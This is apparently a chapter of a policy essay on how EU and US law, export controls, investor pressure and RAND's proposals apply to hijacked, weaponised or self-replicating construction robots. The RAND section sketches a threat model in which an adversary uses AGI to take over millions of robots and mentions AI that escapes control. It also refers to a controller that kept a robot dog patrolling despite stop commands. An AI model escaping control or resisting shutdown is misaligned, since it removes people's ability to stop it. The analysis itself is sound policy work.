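No government has an office like the fictional one that issues controllers to rubble-building robots. Lawmakers wrote today's rules for ordinary machines, mostly to protect people from accidents and, more recently, from hackers. A government can also block the sale of a machine to a dangerous buyer, but its lists of controlled goods usually leave out bulldozers.

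### Machine safety in the EU

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), contains some of the most detailed legal requirements for robots' control systems. It applies from 20 January 2027, when it replaces a directive from 2006. (IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* lists the correction from 14 January, the date first published.) The regulation binds companies that make, import or distribute machines for the EU market, and anyone who builds a machine for their own use counts as a manufacturer.

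Several requirements would make hijacking harder. Manufacturers must protect safety-critical software and data against accidental or intentional corruption, and the machine must collect evidence when anyone alters its software. The control system must withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties" that could make the machine dangerous. A mobile machine under remote control may respond only to its intended control units, and it must stop if no validation signal arrives within a set time. After an emergency stop, it must stay still until somebody deliberately restarts it.

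The crane controllers that Trend Micro tested in 2019 would struggle to meet that standard, but the requirements apply only to new machines.

The regulation requires autonomous mobile machines to have an enclosed working area or sensors that detect people and obstacles, and sometimes both. A machine that needs a remote supervisor must not run unless the supervision system is active. The supervisor can only start it, stop it or move it to a safe position.

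The regulation also covers "self-evolving behaviour", which means behaviour that changes as a machine learns, not evolution through copying. Such a machine must not act beyond "its defined task and movement space", and people must be able to correct it at any time. If a system that keeps learning performs a safety function, such as detecting people, an outside body has to assess it before sale. These rules are well suited to the case of an excavator that mistakes an occupied ruin for rubble. Another provision requires that nothing prevent a machine from stopping once somebody has given the command, which would rule out a controller like the one that kept a robot dog on patrol.

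The regulation does much less to restrain owners who mean to do harm. It exempts machines specially designed for military or police purposes, so it would not cover the Panda bulldozer. Manufacturers must consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse", but this means misuse that results from readily predictable human behaviour, such as carelessness. That would be hard to apply to a siege. An excavator may comply with every safety requirement and still dig a trench across a village's only road on its owner's orders.

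The records the regulation requires would not help the villagers much either. Manufacturers must make it possible to keep records of changes to safety software for five years and of automated safety decisions for one year. But these records serve only to show a national authority, at its request, that the machine meets the requirements.

The regulation also exempts research machines built for temporary use in laboratories, which would cover Columbia's budding robot. HEAP built its retaining wall in a public park, so a similar project in the EU would have a weaker claim to the exemption.

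The Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July 2026, amended the European Union's AI Act so that its rules for high-risk systems no longer apply directly to machinery. The European Commission must instead add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Manufacturers should then need only one assessment instead of two, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) by EUROGIP, a French occupational-risk organisation.

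Critics say this leaves workers unprotected in the meantime. Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* describes a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a person and never applies the emergency brake. It argues that the Machinery Regulation has no equivalent to AI Act rules such as those on data governance and quality management.

They are right that the rules are missing, but the two-year gap is less serious than it sounds, because the Omnibus also postponed the high-risk rules for AI in other regulated products to 2 August 2028. Machinery will fall behind those products only if the Commission misses its deadline or writes weaker requirements.

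### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers most hardware and software that can connect to a device or network, including products from foreign makers. According to Mondaq's *The EU Cyber Resilience Act's Vulnerability And Incident Reporting Requirements*, the act also covers a maker's cloud service if the product needs it for one of its functions, so it would probably cover Unitree's cloud service as well as its robots.

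The first duties for manufacturers under the EU Cyber Resilience Act took effect on 11 September 2026. When a manufacturer learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product, or that a severe security incident has occurred, it must warn the authorities within 24 hours and send a fuller notification within 72 hours. For an exploited flaw, it must also send a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. Mondaq's *EU Cyber Resilience Act's New Vulnerability And Incident Reporting Requirements* puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

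This reporting requirement would help contain a worm that was already spreading among excavators. It would not have forced Unitree to report the flaws that Makris, Finisterre and Laflamme found, because nobody is known to have used them to attack robots, and a researcher's demonstration on his own machines doesn't count as an attack.

The EU Cyber Resilience Act's more demanding rules start on 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will then have to design products securely and deal with vulnerabilities for at least five years, or for the product's expected lifespan if that is shorter, but controllers in heavy machinery can stay in service for up to 20 years. According to Mondaq's *EU Cyber Resilience Act Incident Reporting Requirements Now Apply To Manufacturers*, these rules won't cover products already on the market by that date unless someone substantially modifies them. The reporting duties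 already apply to those products.

The Act exempts national security and defence, as well as free software that nobody makes money from, which would include a stone planner that a university published. Like the technical standards on hacking, the Act does not restrain owners.

### Why an ordinary bulldozer escapes export controls

Export controls let a government block a sale to a dangerous buyer. They usually apply to listed goods, which officials define by technical features such as a sensor's sensitivity or a machine tool's precision. A bulldozer, essentially a tractor with a blade, has no such feature to define it by.

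Regulation 2021/821 contains the EU's list of dual-use goods. A separate military list includes construction equipment only if it is specially designed for military use. In the United States, most goods that are not on a specific control list fall into a residual category, EAR99, and exporters can send them to most countries without a licence.

A buyer can get around the distinction between civilian and military machines by modifying a bulldozer after it arrives. The Council on Ethics' *Recommendation to exclude Caterpillar Inc. from the Government Pension Fund Global* (2025) reports that Caterpillar builds the D9 as civilian machinery, and that other parties add armour, weapons and, on some machines, remote control after delivery to Israel. A conversion kit like Panda, which IAI makes for an army, is much easier to regulate than the bulldozer it is fitted to.

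Both systems also have rules for unlisted goods with a military end use. The EU rule applies when the destination is under an arms embargo and the buyer intends to build the goods into military equipment or use them to develop, produce or maintain it. Driving an unmodified bulldozer through a village would not qualify, though armouring one might. The American rule also covers sales to armed forces, but only in certain countries, which include Russia and China but not Israel. For China, it covers only specified goods.

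A government can restrict exports of a machine such as a bulldozer by its destination rather than by its technical features. In May 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the US Commerce Department added bulldozers to the industrial goods that exporters need a licence to send to Russia. Such a measure also blocks machines for building roads and housing, so it is hard to justify except against a country that the government already treats as an enemy.

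Both systems generally exempt software and research that is already public, so they do little to restrict open robotics. Righetti and Boulanin find no regulation specific to dual-use research in robotics, although they expect that roboticists will have to work out whether export controls apply to their projects. Export controls also do not stop someone from buying a used bulldozer at a local auction, as Marvin Heemeyer did.

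### US measures on foreign-made robots

In September 2025, the US Commerce Department began investigating whether imports of robots and industrial machinery threaten national security, under a law that allows the president to impose tariffs or other restrictions. That December, the Federal Communications Commission barred new foreign-made drone models from receiving the radio approval they need for sale in the United States.

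Restricting imports makes sense as protection against a foreign government ordering a manufacturer to sabotage its robots through an update, but it is a poor substitute for security testing. The crane controllers that accepted replayed commands came from both European and Asian makers, and a domestic robot with a shared key would be as easy to hijack as an imported one.

### Pressure on Caterpillar

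Caterpillar's bulldozers reach Israel through the US Foreign Military Sales programme. The US government buys the machines from the company and transfers them to Israel, so it is a party to the sale as well as the judge of whether the sale is acceptable. In 2024 it halted transfers while it reviewed its rules on weapons exports, because of the humanitarian consequences of the war in Gaza and the occupation of the West Bank. It authorised them again in spring 2025, under a new president.

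The Council on Ethics, which then advised Norway's sovereign wealth fund on which companies to exclude, had considered Caterpillar in 2024 but dropped the case when deliveries stopped. Under the fund's rules, exclusion depends on the risk of future harm and is not a punishment for past conduct. The American halt therefore protected Caterpillar from losing an investor, and the company came under scrutiny again when deliveries resumed.

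The Council accepted that makers of construction machinery are usually hard to hold responsible, because a machine may change hands several times and do many kinds of work years after it leaves the factory. It treated Caterpillar differently because the company knew where these D9s were going. Caterpillar had confirmed that Israel was the only country to receive D9s through the programme, with the possible exception of a couple of machines for Egypt.

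To assess the harm, the Council relied partly on a 2024 advisory opinion from the International Court of Justice. The court found that Israel broke international law by demolishing Palestinian homes as a punishment, and by demolishing them on a large scale for lacking building permits that it rarely grants. The Council cited UN figures showing that 12,936 structures had been demolished in the West Bank and East Jerusalem since 2009, about 80% of them officially for lack of a permit. It judged that the destruction in Gaza went well beyond military necessity, but acknowledged that the army may also use D9s lawfully and that other weapons caused much of the damage there.

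Caterpillar told the Council that it was difficult to monitor how customers used its equipment after delivery. It also said that the American authorities assessed these sales, and cited possible delivery restrictions as evidence. It did not comment on a draft of the recommendation.

The first answer is reasonable for a bulldozer that has been resold twice, but much less so when the destination is known in advance. Makers and dealers can also keep some control after a sale, as the remote shutdown of stolen John Deere tractors showed. The second answer was strongest during the halt. Once Washington had approved new deliveries, the company was relying on a check that no longer blocked them.

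On 2 July 2025, the Council on Ethics recommended that Norway's wealth fund exclude Caterpillar. Norges Bank, the central bank that runs the fund, announced the exclusion on 25 August. The fund had held 1.17% of the company, worth $2.1 billion, according to Daily Sabah's *Norway wealth fund excludes Caterpillar, 5 Israeli banks over Gaza*. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reports that Caterpillar was the first non-Israeli company the fund had divested from over actions in Israel and the Palestinian territories.

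Construction Briefing's *Trump administration ‘troubled’ by Norway wealth fund’s divestment from Caterpillar* reports that the US government raised the decision with Norway, and that Senator Lindsey Graham suggested retaliating with tariffs and visa revocations. Norway's finance minister, Jens Stoltenberg, replied that the decision was not political and that Norges Bank had made it independently.

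Norway has since weakened the process. The Council on Ethics' *Annual Report 2025* explains that interim guidelines replaced the old ones later that year. The Council still gives Norges Bank information about companies, using the same criteria, but no longer recommends excluding them. The bank decides how to use the information.

The sale probably didn't keep any bulldozers out of Israel. When a fund sells shares, another investor buys them, and the company can keep filling its orders. The decision may have embarrassed Caterpillar and shown other manufacturers that "we only sell the machine" is a weak defence when they know the buyer. The American halt was far more direct while it lasted, though it seems to have encouraged the Israeli army to make greater use of explosive carriers.

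### The pledge not to weaponise robots

In October 2022 six robot makers promised in an open letter not to put weapons on their agile, general-purpose robots or help others do so, and to review customers' plans when possible. They also called on governments to regulate. IEEE Spectrum lists the six as Boston Dynamics, Unitree, Agility Robotics, Clearpath Robotics, ANYbotics and Open Robotics.

The six companies that signed the letter said they did not object to existing technologies that states use to defend themselves and enforce their laws. Their pledge also does not stop other robot makers from selling to buyers who want an armed machine.

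Righetti and Boulanin call the effort "very narrow in scope", and it is even narrower for construction robots. None of the six companies is known mainly for bulldozers or excavators, and the promise concerns added weapons, which a bulldozer doesn't need to cause harm. A company could keep the promise and still sell a digging robot to someone who planned to cut off a village.

Boston Dynamics backs its promise with terms of use that prohibit weaponisation, which give it grounds to act against a customer.

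The company also supported a bill introduced in Massachusetts in 2023, as did the state's branch of the American Civil Liberties Union. The bill proposed fines for making, selling or using a robot with a mounted weapon, with exceptions for the military, its contractors and police bomb disposal. It also covered using a robot to threaten, harass or physically restrain someone.

That second part is the better model for construction machines, because it depends on what a person does with the robot rather than what the robot carries. It might well have covered Rufus Terrill's BumBot, or an excavator left idling outside a tenant's home on a landlord's orders. But no state law would apply to a foreign army, and the bill exempted the American army from its ban on weapons.

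### RAND's proposals

In *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) at RAND, an American research organisation, consider a longer-term risk. Their main concern is that an adversary could use artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can, to take over large numbers of robots. They warn that a single software update could put millions of robots under an enemy's control.

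They set out four levels of harm for three kinds of attacker:

| Attacker | Intimidation | Violence | Considerable damage | Catastrophic damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile states | Stalking or threatening leaders, key staff and their families | A continuing campaign of violence | An insurgency that combines people, AI and robots | General warfare with the same combination |
| Organised groups | Stalking or threatening rival groups | A series of assaults | A terror campaign | Several mass-casualty attacks |
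| Individuals | Stalking people and their families, or extorting money | Isolated or occasional assaults | One mass-casualty attack | None listed |

The most detailed catastrophe Vermeer and colleagues describe is an attack on the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach. Hijacked robots, vehicles and drones carry explosives to hundreds of oil and gas tanks, while other vehicles block the highways and locomotives block the railway. About a million people live or work in the area, and the attack would disrupt a third of America's container shipping. They don't estimate how likely this scenario is.

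It hardly mentions construction machines, but they would fit in easily. A hijacked bulldozer could block a highway for longer than a car could. A milder case, a bulldozer idling at the end of a street, belongs under intimidation.

The table leaves out some of the best-documented harm. Vermeer and colleagues exclude robots that a hostile state builds itself and sends to war, because their concern is robots that an attacker turns against the robots' own workplace. Their framework therefore mainly covers hijacking and AI that escapes control, and is of little use to people whose homes an army demolishes with its own machines.

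#### Three layers of protection

Vermeer and colleagues describe protection as a pyramid with safe design at the bottom. Robots should cope with damage and software faults, fail gradually, and move to a safe place if they can no longer do their job. People should monitor hazardous work at crucial points. The middle layer is physical and digital security, to stop anyone from tampering with a robot or hacking it.

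Legal measures include making manufacturers and sellers liable for harm, setting voluntary or compulsory standards, and banning the riskiest uses or combinations of abilities. Restrictions would depend on where a robot is used. For example, a vacuum-cleaning robot would need few rules in most homes and more on a military base, and it would be banned from a command centre or the Oval Office.

They also list example policies, some of which would suit construction machines better than others:

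| Example policy | Purpose | Likely effect on construction machines |
|---|---|---|
| Ban AGI from the controllers of mobile robots, and use narrower AI instead | Prevent unauthorised behaviour | Little effect on planners like HEAP's, but no general-purpose AI at the controls |
| Ban AGI from building or downloading robot controllers without direct human approval | Stop AI from reprogramming robots | Someone would have to approve and supervise every change of controller |
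| Ban wireless signals except from authorised sources | Prevent hijacking | Useful only if the machine can tell a genuine signal from a copy |
| Limit speed, reach and force | Prevent injuries | Limits low enough to be safe would stop an excavator from digging |
| Allow updates only through a cable at an authorised charging station | Keep out malware and avoid faults during work | Slow for machines that run on diesel and rarely leave a site |
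| Require a secure channel for authorised human control | Let people steer a robot away from danger | Another target for a hijacker |
| Require receivers that obey keep-away signals | Protect vulnerable sites | Could protect a hospital, if the owner couldn't remove the receiver |
| Require safe ways to shut down | Avoid people first, then critical infrastructure | Fairly simple on level ground, once the machine has lowered its load |
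| Require a beacon that broadcasts location and status | Confirm that an approaching robot is harmless | Could warn people nearby, but a hijacker might fake it |

The policies conflict with each other. A robot that ignores most wireless signals is safer from hijackers, yet three of the other proposals would require it to accept one. Vermeer and colleagues deal with this by making exceptions for authorised channels, so the protection depends on how well the robot checks who is transmitting. The rule on updates would have blocked a worm that installed itself as a wireless update, but it could also leave thousands of machines unprotected until their owners plugged them in.

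The first ban already looks difficult, because general-purpose language models can now operate robot arms. People disagree about whether such a model counts as AGI, so a law would have to define the banned controllers by what they can do.

#### Least functionality

Vermeer and colleagues take their main design principle, least functionality, from cybersecurity. A system should have only the abilities it needs for its job, so that an attacker has less to misuse. They point out that a hacked Roomba can do far less harm than a hacked humanoid. Under this principle, a robot that doesn't need to handle objects shouldn't have hands, and one that follows a simple route shouldn't carry a computer powerful enough to run a large AI model. A maker that wanted to add an ability would have to justify it.

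This advice is sensible for general-purpose robots, but no regulator could ask a bulldozer's maker to leave off the blade, because the machine needs it to work. The principle still applies to the electronics. For example, a machine that only levels one quarry doesn't need a connection that lets someone drive it from another country.

#### The economic cost

Vermeer and colleagues find "few—if any" ways to restrict combinations of abilities in every setting without an economic cost, since the abilities that make a robot dangerous usually make it valuable too. Enforcement would also be hard, because malicious builders would ignore a ban, legitimate companies might obey its wording while defeating its purpose, and inspectors could not easily keep up with millions of robots.

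They nevertheless want the United States to start building institutions now, while designs are still easy to change. Their models include the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates air safety, and the regulators that watch for risks to the whole financial system. They also suggest protecting American robot makers from Chinese competition and limiting exports of sensitive technology.

The case for early security requirements is convincing, because authenticated commands cost little to include in a new controller, while adding them to an old one may require someone to climb a crane. The case for early, broad bans on what robots can do is weaker, because they would give up benefits immediately to prevent an attack whose likelihood nobody has estimated. An agency that certified robots would also have no more power over a foreign army than the EU's market inspectors have.

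### Whether any rule covers self-replication

None of these laws and proposals directly addresses machines that build copies of themselves. The AI Act's preamble mentions self-replication among the possible risks of powerful AI models, but the term there refers to software that copies itself. Vermeer and colleagues come closest, suggesting that governments could ban fully autonomous operations that manufacture, assemble and deliver hazardous materials. A robot that turned rubble into more robots would not obviously fall under that ban. The Foresight Institute's guidelines address physical replicators, but they are voluntary and concern nanotechnology.

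Ordinary machinery law would still apply to some extent. If the company with ten rubble-building machines put them to work in an EU country after January 2027, it would probably count as the manufacturer of every copy, because it would be making machines for its own use. Each copy would have to meet the safety requirements, and the company would need documents to prove it. A copy that differed from the original design might need a new assessment, which would give inspectors a reason to look for variants that could spread. If they found a dangerous one, the authorities could order the company to correct or withdraw it.

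But the regulation does not limit the number of machines. All 10,240 in the earlier example would be lawful if they met the requirements. The duties fall on people and companies, so if the company went bankrupt and its robots carried on copying themselves, the authorities would have nobody to give orders to and would have to stop the robots themselves. Replicators specially designed for military use would be exempt.

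A detailed law on physical replicators is probably premature while every known self-copying robot depends on parts that people supply. A simpler first step would be to apply the principle of least functionality. A regulator could require a company to explain why a construction robot needs to copy itself before allowing the robot out of the laboratory. Few companies would have a good reason on Earth, where a factory can usually build the same machines sooner.
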